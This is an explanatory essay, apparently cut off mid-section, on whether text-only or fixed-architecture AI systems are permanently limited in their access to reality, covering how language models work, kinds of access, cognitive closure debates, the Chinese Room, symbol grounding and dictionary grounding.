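# Are text-only or fixed-architecture AI systems permanently limited in their access to reality?

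## What does it mean for an AI system to have access to reality?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text before it. Such models run today's chatbots and coding assistants, and some of them learned only from written text. They can write at length about coastlines, toothache and the colour of rust, although they have only received what people wrote about these things. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what this implies. One worry, the symbol grounding problem, is that such a system manipulates words that aren't connected to anything in the world. Another comes from an older debate about whether a human mind, or any given kind of mind, might be unable in principle to grasp certain truths. Philosophers call this condition cognitive closure, and a machine with few inputs and a rigid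 design seems likely to have it. Others reject both worries because they think people have described so much of the world in writing that a good enough reader could recover most of it.

Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean. "Access to reality" covers several relations, and a system may have some without the others. "Limited" may mean limited today, limited for as long as the system has a certain design, or limited because it is a machine. The design features that critics have in mind also differ from one another, which is easier to see once one knows how a language model works.

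### From text to prediction

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or fragments. A vocabulary of whole words would be enormous and would still miss rare ones, while single letters would make every text very long, so most tokenizers compromise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", in which one such tokenizer keeps the common words whole but splits the city's name into "Lei" and "den". These splits need not match units of meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer divides "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", and that GPT-3 received 940 as one token but 941 as two, which partly explains its trouble with arithmetic.

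Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that represents a point in a space of many dimensions. Training adjusts the positions of these points. "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew", so their vectors end up close together without anyone labeling both as hot drinks. Directions in the space can also carry meaning. In one well-known early system, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a point near "queen". A modern network passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. After the last layer, the network assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

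The numbers that govern all this mixing are the network's weights, or parameters, and they start out random. Given "The cat is on the", an untrained network does no better than chance. The training procedure compares its probabilities with the token that really came next, say "mat", and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made "mat" more likely. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A model that gave "mat" a probability of 0.5 incurs an error of about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. After billions of such steps the model predicts well, and in doing so it has also learned how probable whole texts are, since the probability of a sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

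P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

Here the bar means "given", and longer texts add more factors. Developers usually then train the model further by having people rank its answers and adjusting the weights to favour the kind of answer people preferred.

The procedure compares text with text, and people's judgements of text with other judgements of text, without involving an actual cat at any point.

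### One channel, frozen weights, fixed architecture

Someone who says a language model is cut off from the world may be objecting to its single input channel, its frozen weights, or its fixed architecture. A system can have any one of these limitations without the others.

An input channel is a route by which outside signals reach an AI system. A text-only model, in the strict sense, learned from text alone and takes in and produces only text. Most leading public models of late 2026 are multimodal, meaning they also take in images, sound, video or other sensor data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text and images as inputs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* model card lists text, images, audio and video, and Google trained that model on all four.

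Adding an input channel to a language model is simpler than it may sound. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a separate network, the vision encoder, that turns a picture into a grid of numerical features. A second, smaller component converts those features into vectors of the same length as the vectors for words. The model inserts them into the sequence where the picture belongs, and the same layers process both kinds of vector. By that stage, a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" are both lists of numbers, though the numbers were produced in different ways.

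Text-only models still exist, though their makers have been replacing them. The clearest examples are two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls them text-only, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes their training data as text-only and mostly English. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is newer and larger, with 550 billion weights. According to the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report*, its initial training used 20 trillion tokens of text, and NVIDIA classifies it as text-to-text. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 accepts only text, according to the company's page *GLM-5.3*, but it may still have been trained on images. Text-only models are still common among those small enough to run on a desktop computer. Eight of the twenty models measured in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) had no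 vision encoder.

Still, the trend is clearly toward multimodal models. Z.ai first released GLM-5.3-Flash, which *Model Overview* presents as the first natively multimodal model in its series. It then released GLM-5.4 with vision on 23 November 2026, as TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported. In September, DeepSeek (2026) retired both V4-Flash and a separate experimental version that could handle images, and replaced them with the multimodal V4.1-Flash.

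A model that receives only text can still get current information. OpenAI built the gpt-oss models to search the web and run Python code, and GLM-5.3 can call external tools. The results come back as text, but the information in them may be only a minute old. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this arrangement as a model plus a "harness", ordinary computer code that builds the model's inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. It is useful to ask whether a claim about a text-only system concerns the model alone or the model with its harness, because the harness may be connected to a camera even when the model is not.

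Most deployed models have frozen weights, which stay the same after training however many conversations the model takes part in. GPT-6 Astra can take in a photograph from this morning, but OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff date for its built-in knowledge and does not offer customers fine-tuning, the extra training that would change its weights. A model can still respond to newer information in the prompt, and it can pick up a new task from a few examples given there, an ability that Millière and Buckner discuss as in-context learning. The adaptation lasts only while the examples remain in the input. The next conversation starts from the same weights, so nothing carries over unless something outside the network stores it.

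A network's architecture is its structure, including the number of layers, how they connect, and which encoders first process the input. Engineers choose it before training and rarely change it afterwards, so "fixed architecture" describes practically every system in use, even multimodal ones. Training can still change the weights a great deal. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training, which raised the score on one test of exploiting software flaws from 24.4% to 54.4%.

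Channels can also change while the main network keeps the same architecture. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of a family of text models continued training them on a mixture of text, images and audio. They preserved the architecture and brought in the new kinds of data through the tokenizer. If the tokenizer counts as part of the architecture, however, then the architecture did change at the front end, and a system whose front end can never change has no way to take input from a newly added camera.

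Sometimes only part of a model is frozen. Most of the models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, have frozen encoders for vision and audio. A fixed set of layers also need not mean a fixed amount of computation. GLM-5.4 runs one set of layers repeatedly with the same weights, a design that 罗 (2026) calls a Loop Transformer in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*.

### Four kinds of access

Suppose an AI system's only input is a written log from a greenhouse with three thermometers. Every ten minutes, an instrument adds a line recording the time, the thermometer's number and the temperature. The system learns from this log and receives new lines as they are added. What access does it have to the greenhouse?

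It certainly has causal access, which means that it affects a thing, or is affected by it, through some chain of causes. Warm air alters the sensor, the instrument records a figure, the figure becomes tokens, and the tokens change the numbers inside the network. If the afternoon had been cooler, the state of the network would have been different. This is real contact with the world, but many things have it, including the greenhouse door, which swells in damp weather.

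Referential access means having words or thoughts that are about a particular thing. Suppose the system outputs "24 degrees at noon", and a second greenhouse in another town happens to have a log identical to the first. Which greenhouse is the forecast about? One answer is that it is about the greenhouse that produced the log. Another is that it is about neither, and that the figures are about something only when a gardener reads them. The log contains no information that would settle which answer is right, and more entries of the same kind would not help.

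Structural access means knowing how things are related and how they behave, without knowing what they are like to perceive. The system may do fairly well at this. It can find that the readings rise after sunrise, that thermometer 3 lags thermometer 1 by forty minutes, and that all three occasionally drop sharply for a short time, as they would if someone left the door open. It can predict tomorrow's readings better than the gardener can. But it might treat an unlabelled record of the tides the same way, so a sceptic will say that it has learned the pattern of the numbers and nothing about heat.

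Experiential access means knowing what something is like by perceiving or feeling it. The log doesn't record what 35 degrees feels like on the skin. A person with only the log would still have an advantage over the system, because they can remember being in hot rooms. A better instrument, such as a thermal camera, would add structure, but it is far from obvious that it would give the system any experience of heat.

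A system can have one of these relations to the greenhouse without the others. An untrained network with random weights, fed the same log, has only causal access. A system trained on the output of a simulator could know in detail how greenhouses behave without ever having been affected by this one, though whoever wrote the simulator presumably had some experience with greenhouses. Similarly, a system trained on the log could know that afternoons are hotter than mornings even though the log leaves out the feeling of warmth, and the accuracy of its forecasts would not show that it feels anything.

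### What would make a limit permanent?

A limit is permanent if no further data, training, computation or ingenuity could remove it while the stated restriction holds. A limit can be permanent in this sense even if engineers later lift the restriction.

People often use the sentence "language models have no access to reality" for three different claims. The weakest is that present systems lack a certain kind of access. A stronger one is that any system under a given restriction, such as having text as its only input, must always lack it. The strongest is that all AI systems must lack it, whatever their inputs and design.

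Suppose someone adds a camera to a text-only system, and the new system has the access in question. The claim that no AI system could have this access is then false. But the claim that every text-only system lacks it is not refuted, because the new system is not text-only. The claim about present systems is not refuted either, because it described the systems that existed at the time. For example, GLM-5.3 still did not accept pictures after Z.ai gave GLM-5.4 vision. Critics sometimes confuse these claims in the other direction, by showing that a text-only model must miss something and then concluding that machines can never know it.

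The claims also need different kinds of support. A test can show that a present system lacks a capacity, but a later test may show that its successor has it. To prove that every possible system under a restriction must fail, one needs an argument about the restriction itself, because no number of failed tests is enough. A popular mistake, which Millière and Buckner call the "Redescription Fallacy", is to conclude that a language model cannot know or mean anything because it only predicts the next token or only does statistics. They point out that, by the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers that strike strings. The low-level description may be correct, but the critic still needs evidence that a system of that description cannot have the capacity. They add that a model's architecture, training objective, size and data are often not enough to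 settle the question, and that one has to examine what the trained network does and how it does it. This is good advice about most capacities, but it does not rule out arguments about the restriction itself, and some of those succeed.

The greenhouse gives a small example. If the system fails to notice that thermometer 3 trails thermometer 1, more training may well fix that. But suppose the thermometer rounds to whole degrees, and the log is identical for two mornings when the air was 21.2 and 21.4 degrees. A system that has only the log can't tell which morning was warmer, however large it is or however long it trains, because nothing in its input depends on the difference. A finer thermometer would record the difference.

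## Do limited senses and a fixed mind cut any thinker off from part of the world?

Human sense organs lose distinctions, much as the greenhouse thermometer does. The eye responds to only a narrow band of electromagnetic radiation, and two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical. Philosophers and biologists were arguing about what this implies for humans and animals long before language models existed. Some began with the senses, while others began with the structure of the mind and argued that even a thinker with excellent senses must be unable to grasp part of reality.

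### What the senses leave out

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that people know things only as they appear. He held that space and time are forms that human sensibility imposes on whatever affects it, and that the understanding organises the result with basic concepts such as cause and substance. Nobody, in his view, can know what things are like apart from these forms and concepts, as "things in themselves". A better microscope would not help, because whatever it revealed would also appear in space and time. If Kant was right, this limit is permanent, but it would not undermine ordinary science. He regarded Newton's physics as genuine knowledge of the world we experience. In the nineteenth century Adolf Trendelenburg objected that Kant had overlooked the possibility that space is both a form of our sensibility and a feature of the things themselves.

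The biologist Jakob von Uexküll applied a similar idea to zoology. He used the German word *Umwelt*, "surroundings", for the world as it exists for a particular animal, made up only of what it can sense and act on. His most famous example is the tick. She has no eyes, and she may wait on a twig for a very long time until she detects butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, and lets go. If she lands on an animal, she crawls through the hair to a warm bare patch, bores in and drinks. Uexküll reported that she will drink other liquids through a membrane if the temperature is right. Her world therefore contains a smell, some texture and some warmth, but not mammals as a zoologist knows them. This is partly because she receives so few signals, and partly because she could not draw inferences from any signals, however many she had. A zoologist who received only the tick's signals, printed on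 a strip of paper, could begin to work out that their sources come and go at certain hours and are all about equally warm.

Thomas Nagel's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) concerns experiential access. A bat finds insects by calling out and listening for the echoes, and Nagel assumes that there is something it is like for the bat to do this. People can't discover what it is like by imagining that they have webbed arms and hang upside down all day, since they would only learn what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does. Knowing how the bat's brain works wouldn't be enough either, because the sciences describe things in ways that don't depend on a particular point of view, whereas an experience essentially belongs to one. Yet a zoologist can know a great deal about echolocation without having a bat's experiences. For example, sound travels at about 343 metres per second,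 so if an echo returns after 10 milliseconds, the insect is about 1.7 metres away. Even if Nagel is right, then, people can still have structural access. His argument also applies to other beings trying to understand humans. He remarks that Martians who could not imagine human experience would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing it is like to be human.

Most perceptual scientists think that natural selection has made human perception roughly accurate, since an animal that mistakes a tiger for a rabbit will leave few descendants. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash disputed this in *The interface theory of perception* (2015). They compared perception to a computer desktop. A blue icon for a text file is useful although the file is neither blue nor rectangular, and they think that space, time and physical objects may be useful to us without resembling anything in objective reality. Some animals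 certainly rely on crude cues. Male jewel beetles have ignored females in favour of brown beer bottles. Dragonflies find water for their eggs by looking for horizontally polarised light, and some lay their eggs on shiny tombstones, which also reflect it.

Hoffman and colleagues define a perceptual strategy as a function P: W → X, which assigns an experience in the set X to each state of the world in the set W. In the strongest kind of realism, X equals W and P preserves all the structure of the world. In a weaker realist strategy, experiences can be nothing like states of the world, as long as P preserves the relations among those states. For example, saltier water always produces an experience further along some scale. A strict interface strategy preserves no such structure and instead sorts states of the world by their value to the animal.

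These strategies then compete in simulations of natural selection, which Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) describe in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. Each simulated animal starts with a random mapping from resources to percepts and uses it to choose what to forage. Animals that collect larger payoffs are more likely to have offspring, which inherit a combination of their parents' mappings, with occasional mutations. After many generations, strict interface strategies had taken over and veridical ones, which represent the world as it is, had effectively died out. Hoffman's slogan for this result is "fitness beats truth".

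A simplified version of one of the examples in this debate shows why it happens. Suppose that the salinity s of pools varies evenly from 0 to 100, that a frog's eggs do best at 50, and that the payoff for laying them in a pool is 50 − |s − 50|. The frog has only two percepts. If they correspond to "below 50" and "above 50", each goes with an average payoff of 25, and the frog might as well choose at random. If they correspond to "between 25 and 75" and "anything else", the averages are 37.5 and 12.5. When a frog of the second kind chooses between two pools, at least one of them falls in the better group three times out of four, so its expected payoff is

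0.75 × 37.5 + 0.25 × 12.5 = 31.25

This frog wins, although it cannot tell nearly fresh water from brine. If eggs did better the saltier the water, "below 50" and "above 50" would be the more useful percepts. Hoffman and colleagues accept that accurate perception can survive natural selection in such cases, where payoff rises steadily with the real quantity.

Berke and colleagues object that animals have more than one goal. Suppose the frog also eats fly larvae, which live mostly in fresh water. The percepts that worked for egg-laying don't help it find larvae, because they group fresh water with brine. The frog could avoid this problem if its perception changed with each goal, but perception mostly doesn't work like that. A stick looks the same whether you want to burn it or hit someone with it. A frog with four percepts, for four successive ranges of salinity, could look for the middle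 two when laying and the lowest when hungry. In their simulations, the difference between interface and veridical systems disappeared as the number of independent goals grew. People have many goals and keep inventing new ones, so the objection is more serious when the theory is applied to people than to frogs.

Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, argues that the interface theory depends on misunderstandings about perceptual representation. The frog may show the problem, since a frog that correctly sees a pool as good for eggs has got something right, even if it has learned nothing about salt. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* accuses the theory of contradicting itself and of ending in solipsism, the position that one can know only that one's own mind exists. There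 is at least a tension, because the evidence about beetles and tombstones came from people looking at physical objects in space. If perception hides the truth about such objects, it is unclear why anyone should trust that evidence. The simulations make a good case that selection can favour percepts that merge different states of the world, but it is a much larger step to say that a thinker with such percepts could never discover the difference.

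### What a definite mental structure rules out

Better senses would be little use to a thinker who lacked the concepts to interpret them. Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, calls a mind epistemically bounded if its organisation places significant constraints on the beliefs it can have, and he argues that human minds must be bounded. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out the argument in four steps, which in plainer words are:

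1. Human minds have a structure of their own, which they bring to experience.
2. A mind with such a structure can think only certain thoughts.
3. A mind that can think only certain thoughts must be closed to some significant truths about the world.
4. Therefore human minds are closed to some significant truths about the world.

The first step is hard to deny. Fodor remarks that really unstructured objects, such as bricks, don't learn anything. He puts the second more cautiously, as something that would be hard for any theory of the mind to avoid. His own reason for the third was his belief that all our basic concepts, including that of a proton, are innate. If people can form new concepts only by combining the ones they were born with, those combinations may not include the concepts needed for true science. Vlerick finds this implausible and wonders whether Aristotle was really born with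 the ingredients of the concept of a computer. But the four-step argument doesn't depend on innate concepts, or even on evolution. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) point out in *The end of science?* that Fodor meant it to apply to every cognitive system.

The linguist Noam Chomsky reaches a similar conclusion from biology. He distinguishes problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't. Heredity was a problem even before anyone knew the structure of DNA. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) considers the existence of mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genetic endowment that lets a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevents it from growing wings, and he expects the innate capacities that let people do science to impose limits too. We need these capacities to get from scattered evidence to a theory,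 but those that lead us readily to some theories will keep us from others. Rats cannot learn to run a maze whose correct turns depend on prime numbers, however long they train, because they have no concept of a prime. A differently built intelligence might find humans just as incapable of some tasks, so Chomsky treats a mystery as relative to a kind of organism. The analogy makes it plausible that there are human mysteries, but it doesn't help us tell them apart from problems we haven't solved yet.

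In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn claims that human minds are cognitively closed to how the brain produces consciousness, meaning that our ways of forming concepts cannot extend to the property that explains it. He assumes that this is a natural property of the brain, so that consciousness is not a miracle, and then rules out each way of finding it. Introspection acquaints us with our experiences but doesn't reveal how they depend on the brain. Perception presents the brain as an object in space, with a shape, a texture and smaller parts, and McGinn thinks that no spatial property could let us understand how the brain has experiences.

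That leaves inference, which is how physicists came to know about things that nobody can perceive. McGinn replies that we form theoretical concepts by extending the concepts we use for what we observe, as when we think of a molecule as a very small object. He argues that we need only more physical properties to explain what we observe in a brain, so this kind of inference will never lead to consciousness or to whatever explains it. He also draws on Nagel's bat to argue that a general theory of how brains produce experience would have to explain bats' experiences too, and that we can't form the concept needed to understand that part. He thinks larger brains would not help our descendants if they still formed concepts in the same way, but he leaves open whether some very different mind could solve the problem.

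The step about inference is the most doubtful. Physicists have introduced concepts, such as the curvature of space-time, that are much further from everyday objects than McGinn's molecule. Another objection is that much of his evidence is our own bafflement. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that bafflement shows at most that we could not grasp the right theory intuitively, and that we might still find and use it. Boudry and colleagues give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners and 32 edges, though they may be unable to picture it as they picture a cube. Similarly, physicists make accurate predictions with quantum mechanics while admitting that it makes little sense to them.

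Chomsky himself describes something like this in the history of physics. Newton thought it absurd that bodies should attract one another across empty space, and later scientists gradually stopped trying to make the world itself intelligible and settled for intelligible theories. People may disagree about whether physicists overcame the mystery or just got used to it, but they gained a great deal of structural access to gravity.

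### Other ways of representing, and minds with help

Vlerick's first reply is to the third step of Fodor's argument. He imagines two creatures that represent points in space differently. One uses a pair of coordinates, such as (0.3, 0.6) in a square whose sides have length 1. The other divides the square into four smaller squares, divides each of those into four, and so on, and finds the same point by going to the upper left, then the lower right, then the lower left, for as many steps as it likes. The second creature may be unable to understand coordinates, yet it can represent every point the first one can, just as precisely. Similarly, a bat locates a fly by echo and a frog locates one by sight, and English, French and Dutch speakers use different sentences for the fact that the cat is on the mat. So even if humans could never use some ways of representing the world, it does not follow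 that there is some part of the world they could not represent.

Vlerick suggests that the mistake is tempting if we think of a true representation as a mirror image, because then there can be only one for each state of the world. He prefers the philosopher Alvin Goldman's comparison, in which a true representation fits the world as clothes fit a body. Many garments can fit the same person, but it is still a fact that others don't.

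This is a good reply to the claim that constraints entail closure, but the two creatures are a favourable example because their systems preserve all the same distinctions. The egg-laying frog, by contrast, has only two percepts for salinity. Pools that differ in salinity can give it the same percept, and no translation of that percept can recover the difference. We therefore have to check which distinctions each way of representing keeps.

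The second reply deals with some of the distinctions that a creature's own faculties lose. Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn judge the reach of human knowledge by what a brain can do unaided. Vlerick objects that nobody does science unaided, and says that judging human knowledge this way is like judging a crane by its operator's strength. McGinn (1994), in *The Problem of Philosophy*, compares our intellectual incapacities to our inability to fly, and Vlerick answers that we fly in aeroplanes. Scientists divide the work among themselves and build on what earlier generations learned. They use writing to record more than anyone can remember, and mathematics to reason about quantities nobody can picture. Their instruments turn things we cannot sense into things we can.

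Vlerick also discusses a colour-blind man who learns to sort red objects from others by relying on his wife, and a scientist who identifies acids with litmus paper. Without gaining a new kind of experience, each can reliably pick out a property that his senses miss and go on to investigate how it behaves.

McGinn might say that tools only add processing power, when what we lack is the right kind of concept. Vlerick thinks that tools also change the way people reason. He points out that Kant thought the human mind could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute. Einstein, with the help of mathematics and earlier physicists' work, conceived of relativity, so this was not a permanent limit on human thought. Proving that people are closed to some property would therefore require showing that no possible tool, including those nobody has imagined, could compensate for our constraints.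 Vlerick thinks no one has shown this.

He accepts that, given our constraints, some aspects of the world may still turn out to be beyond us, and rejects only the inference from constraints to closure. Boudry and colleagues make the same concession, although they expect that enquiry would end gradually, with each advance taking more effort than the last, rather than stop suddenly. Pessimists claim that closure follows in principle, so it is fair to ask them for a proof, but optimists who say that the right tool must exist have no proof either. Some limits also have little to do with minds. Nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but Vlerick and Boudry do not count this as cognitive closure, because any observer in our position would have the same difficulty.

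### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch is more confident. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that people are universal explainers, who can in principle explain anything that has an explanation, and he expects the same of a true artificial intelligence. Part of his case comes from the theory of computation. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, and a person with pencil and paper can carry out the same steps. Notebooks and machines could make up for a slow brain or a small memory, and Deutsch does not believe we have any other kind of handicap. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the journalist John Horgan reports that Deutsch rejects the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory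 is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch thinks accepting this would be like going back to a belief in magic.

Horgan sides with Rees. He argues that natural selection designed us to reproduce, and that most physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works rather than because they understand it. Chomsky grants that the search for better explanations may never end, but objects that an infinite range can still leave things out, just as the infinitely many sentences of English include none in Greek.

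Another difficulty with Deutsch's argument from computation is that carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. A clerk with enough paper and time could do all the arithmetic in a weather-forecasting program without learning that the figures had anything to do with weather. Deutsch could answer that the clerk can wonder what the figures are for, and can invent and test explanations until one works. Perhaps people can always do this, but that is a claim about human creativity, and the mathematics of universal computers doesn't establish it.

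Universality also requires unlimited memory and time, which no real brain or computer has. Whether a particular neural network is universal even in principle depends on how it runs. And universality doesn't supply missing information, such as the fractions of a degree that the greenhouse thermometer rounds away.

### The parity argument

The parity argument is that limited inputs and a fixed structure do not by themselves make an AI system less able than people to know the world. People also have limited senses and minds with a definite structure, yet we know a good deal about ultraviolet light and distant galaxies, so these facts are not enough to cut a thinker off from such things. A critic could instead choose an example that no human can know either, such as Kant's things in themselves. That limit may be real, but it gives no reason to think machines are worse off than people.

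Pessimists such as McGinn supply much of the support for the view that every thinker is limited in this way. McGinn says that limits follow directly from having any determinate psychology, and he finds them implicit in every substantial theory of concepts. Some theories derive concepts from sense experience, some from what a body is disposed to do, and others from causal contact with things in the environment. On any of these theories, a thinker's senses, body and history will leave it without some concepts that another thinker could have. He also warns that such theories tend to draw the limits too narrowly, because they understate what a mind can create from what it receives.

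The parity argument doesn't imply that all thinkers are equally limited or that all input channels are equally good. A rat and a mathematician both have finite brains, but only the mathematician understands primes. Channels differ in how many distinctions they carry, and a person can walk round an object to get a better look, while a model that learns from a finished text has only the description that someone chose to write. Text may also differ in kind from sensory input. Butyric acid affects a tick whether or not anyone has agreed on a meaning for it, but the word "mammal" is connected to mammals only through the practices of people who use it. The general arguments about finite senses and definite structures don't settle whether this difference matters. To show that a text-only system must miss something that people can know, a critic needs a premise about text in particular.

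## Why might a system trained only on text fail to connect words to things?

Critics usually start from the fact that words are arbitrary. The word "mammal" doesn't look or sound like a mammal, and nobody could work out what it stands for by inspecting it. Other words can explain it, but only to someone who knows what those words stand for, and a text-only model has only ever received words.

### The Chinese Room

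The best-known argument of this kind is about computers in general. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in strings of characters, and he uses the rules to match their shapes and choose which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, although he understands neither the questions nor his answers. A computer running these rules as a program would only be doing what he does. Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely because it runs the right program.

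Many people reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the book and the paper, and that Searle is only one of its parts. He answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. There would then be no system apart from him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) describes another of his answers, in which a gym full of people pass symbols around according to rules. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the people nor the gym would understand Chinese. This is less obvious when we consider that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Others suggest putting the program inside a robot, but Searle held that a camera would only send it more symbols.

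Searle's Chinese Room argument, if correct, applies to every program, including those with cameras, so it doesn't identify a problem specific to text. It also doesn't indicate what a text-only system would get wrong, because Searle assumes that the answers are perfect. In the thought experiment, he lacks the experience of knowing what the characters mean, which he has when he reads English. The argument therefore bears mainly on experiential access.

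### A Chinese dictionary for someone who knows no Chinese

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Harnad used Searle's example to ask how symbols get their meanings. He was writing about symbol systems in a strict sense, in which tokens are combined by explicit rules based only on their arbitrary shapes. People can interpret the results as statements about the world. Harnad asked how that interpretation could belong to the system itself, rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as the meaning of a printed book is.

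Harnad's own example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Suppose you want to learn Chinese as a second language and this dictionary is your only source. Every word you look up leads only to more characters you don't understand. Harnad calls this task difficult but perhaps possible, because people have deciphered ancient scripts by relying on their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks learning Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary would be impossible, and that this is closer to the position of a purely symbolic machine.

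Harnad's solution begins with the senses. A person looking at a horse forms what he calls an iconic representation, an internal copy of the pattern that the horse projects onto the eye. By comparing such copies, the person can judge that two animals look different, but not decide which of them are horses. That decision requires a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that separate horses from donkeys and everything else they might be confused with. Most people learn these features from experience. The person can then attach the name "horse" to the categorical representation, and names learned this way can be combined to introduce others. A child who can pick out horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra at first sight.

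A language model is a neural network rather than a symbol system in Harnad's strict sense, and its vectors are far from arbitrary, since the vector for "coffee" lies close to the one for "tea". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad's problem concerned only symbolic AI, whereas Searle's criticism also covered neural networks. Harnad even proposed that neural networks might learn the features that distinguish horses from donkeys, but those networks would receive images of horses. A network trained only on text can learn how the words "coffee" and "tea" are related, but this leaves open what connects either word to a drink.

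### How many words must come from outside the dictionary?

Harnad's group later worked out how much grounding a dictionary needs. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, treated a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. They ignored words such as "if" and "the", whose role is mainly grammatical. A word can be learned from a starting set if every word in its definition is either in that set or can itself be learned from it. Here is a dictionary of seven words:

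| Word | Content words in its definition |
|---|---|
| water | liquid |
| liquid | water |
| hot | cold |
| cold | hot |
| ice | cold, water |
| steam | hot, water |
| thaw | ice, water |

No definition uses "thaw" or "steam", so a learner can leave them until last. Only the definition of "thaw" uses "ice", so "ice" can wait until just before "thaw". Of the other four words, "water" and "liquid" are defined using each other, as are "hot" and "cold". Someone who knows one word from each pair, such as "water" and "cold", can learn the other five by looking them up, but someone who knows only "water" can learn only "liquid".

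Real dictionaries have the same structure. In a Cambridge dictionary for learners of English, removing the words that no remaining definition needs left 2,241 of 25,132 words. The smallest set that broke every circle of definitions had 373 words. For a Longman dictionary, it had 452 of 31,026. Finding the smallest set is a very hard computing problem, so for two larger dictionaries the researchers used sets that were nearly the smallest, with 1,094 of the 85,195 words in WordNet and 1,396 of the 91,388 in Merriam-Webster. In all four dictionaries, about 1.5% of the words or less would be enough to define the rest.

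A vocabulary may need little direct grounding. Someone who could recognise what 373 well-chosen words in the Cambridge dictionary stand for could in principle learn the other 24,759 by reading. But someone who starts with no words could not learn any from the dictionary. To learn a first word, they would have to understand its definition, which contains at least one content word they don't yet know. A longer dictionary would not help, because the same reasoning applies to it.

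To get these figures, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues ignored word order and used only the first meaning of each word. Harnad has since said that children need far more grounding than the minimum, and that they learn to sort many things before they can name them. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also make an exception for words such as "ochre" and "acetic", which name sensations that a person must have to know what they are. But an earlier paper by Harnad's group, *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), allows that some of the starting words may be grounded innately rather than through experience.

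A more serious limitation is that the proof only covers learners who must understand every word in a definition before they can understand the definition. A language model also starts with no words, but it adjusts to all of them at once, using patterns in trillions of tokens that no dictionary records. The proof shows that a beginner can't start learning words by looking them up, but it leaves open whether a model could start from those patterns. Bender and Koller are the critics who addressed that question most directly.

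### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding.) By form they mean any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between forms and what people use them to communicate:

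M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is the set of pairs (e, i) where e can evoke i. Understanding is the process of getting from e to i. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window, which isn't part of the sentence.

To show what they think would go wrong, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he excels at finding patterns, and in time he can predict how B will reply to almost anything A says. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

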